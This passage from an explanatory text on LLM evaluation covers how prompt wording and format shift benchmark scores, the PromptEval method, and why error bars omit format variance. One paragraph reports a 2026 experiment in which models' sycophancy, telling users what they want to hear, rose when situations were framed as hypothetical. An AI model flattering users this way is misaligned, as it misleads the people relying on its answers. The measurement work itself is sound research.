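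A survey's results depend on what it asks the model to do, even when it balances labels and positions perfectly. In the forced choices between a man and a woman described earlier, Llama 3.1 70B strongly favoured women on one set of scenarios. When Marcuzzi and colleagues instead asked about one person at a time, with questions such as "Should the school hire Mary?", its score was about 0. A model can answer "yes" for both people in the second version, which hides a preference that a forced choice reveals. Neither score is wrong, but reporting only one would misrepresent the model's behaviour.

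Tests of honesty and similar traits have the same problem. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers varied the prompts of three such tests in 26 ways, including formatting, typos and tone, and gave them to 14 models. The tests measured honesty, attempts at persuasion, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more when the researchers varied the prompt than when they repeated the original. The evidence for the other two tests was less clear.

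Most kinds of rewording had no consistent effect across models and tests. The main exception was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy, especially in the less capable models. Each test used only two or three original prompts, and the researchers ran each reworded version four times. These results suggest that wording matters, but they are too few to estimate how much it would change a full test's score or whether it would change which model looked most honest.

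### Sampling many prompts

The usual remedy is to vary the format as well as the names. An evaluator writes a pool of reasonable prompt templates, runs the test with a sample of them, and reports the average and the range. This can take a lot of computation, since running MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions with 100 templates would take 1.4 million runs.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), developed a cheaper method called PromptEval. It runs only a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest from a formula that educational researchers use for school exams:

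P(correct answer to question *j* with template *i*) = σ(θ_i − β_j)

Here θ_i is how helpful the template is, β_j is how hard the question is, and σ is again the logistic function. Like a bias towards a letter, a template has the most effect on questions where the model's answer is least certain.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose which combinations to run, so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.
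2. Fit θ and β to the results. The fit may also use features of the templates, such as whether they contain a colon or a line break, so that similar templates inform each other.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining the results for the questions it was run on with predictions for the others.
4. Sort the estimated scores to find the median template and those near the top and bottom.

One subject in MMLU has about 250 questions, so two ordinary evaluations on it produce about 500 answers. Spread over 100 templates, that is only five answers per template. If the model is right 80% of the time, a plain average of five answers has a standard error of about 18 points. PromptEval is more accurate because it uses the other templates' results to estimate how hard those five questions were. With as many answers as two ordinary evaluations on MMLU produce, it could accurately estimate the distribution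 of scores over 100 templates. Estimating the median takes fewer answers than estimating the extremes.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that a template often helps with some questions and hurts with others, whereas the basic formula assumes that a good template helps with every question. In four models, this interaction between template and question accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual questions. It matters more for predicting the answer to a particular question than for a total score, where many of these effects cancel.

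Maia Polo and colleagues also examined how the MMLU scores of 15 open models varied across 100 templates. The average over all 57 subjects changed relatively little, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, however, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. In another experiment, a model judged the answers of four others using 100 versions of the instructions. The ranking of the four changed in 36% of the versions.

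Sampling can't correct for a poor pool of templates. If every template asks for JSON, the average still includes whatever effect JSON has, just as a pool of quick-sounding names favours the express bus. Taking a majority vote across several formats is useful for getting more stable answers. In Seleznyov and colleagues' test, it reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points, but the resulting score describes the model and the vote together.

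### Why the error bars can be too narrow

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from which questions the evaluator happened to choose, and the other from the randomness with which the model generates its answers. Names and formats add two more. For *N* questions, each asked once with newly drawn names, and *F* formats shared equally among them, the variance of the average score is approximately

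variance = (question + name + sampling) / N + format / F

Each word on the right stands for the variance from that source. The first three variances shrink as the evaluator adds questions, but the last shrinks only if the evaluator adds formats.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of the time, and the question contributes a standard deviation of 35 percentage points to a single result, the names 10 and sampling 15. Suppose also that changing the format typically moves the whole score by 4 points. The table shows what each source adds to the variance, in squared percentage points.

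| Source | 400 questions, one format | 4,000 questions, one format | 400 questions, ten formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3.06 | 0.31 | 3.06 |
| Names | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Sampling | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Format | 16.00 | 16.00 | 1.60 |
| True standard error | 4.5 points | 4.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error without the format term | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |

An evaluator who uses only one prompt format can't estimate how much the choice of format affects the score, because the format never varies in the data. With 4,000 questions, the evaluator would report a margin of error of about 1.2 points when the real one is about 8. Randomising the names reduces their contribution to the error to almost zero, but a different separator could still move the score far outside the reported range. With 400 questions, using ten formats for 40 questions each takes no more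 runs than using one format for all of them, and it nearly halves the true error.

How much this matters depends on the model and the number of questions in the test. A standard deviation of 4 points is slightly below what Seleznyov and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-4.1 they measured 1 point, which would raise the standard error only from 2.0 to 2.2 points with 400 questions, but would double it from 0.6 to 1.2 points with 4,000.

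Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a fuller version of this breakdown to real tests. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all the sources of variance he measured. In the safety test, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of model to judge the answers contributed 44%.

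In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the terms involving wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four versions of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance to changes in the prompt, but they measured how much single answers varied, with typos among the changes and sampling noise included. Both results can hold because many single answers can change while the average hardly moves, as with the renamed Putnam problems.

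Even on MMLU, Messing found that using several wordings helped. Once he had used every question in his pool, repeating them in the same words could not reduce the remaining error from wording, but using the extra runs for other versions of the prompt cut the total error roughly in half. He recommends a small pilot that varies questions, wordings and judges together, so that the evaluator can find the largest source of error before running the full test.
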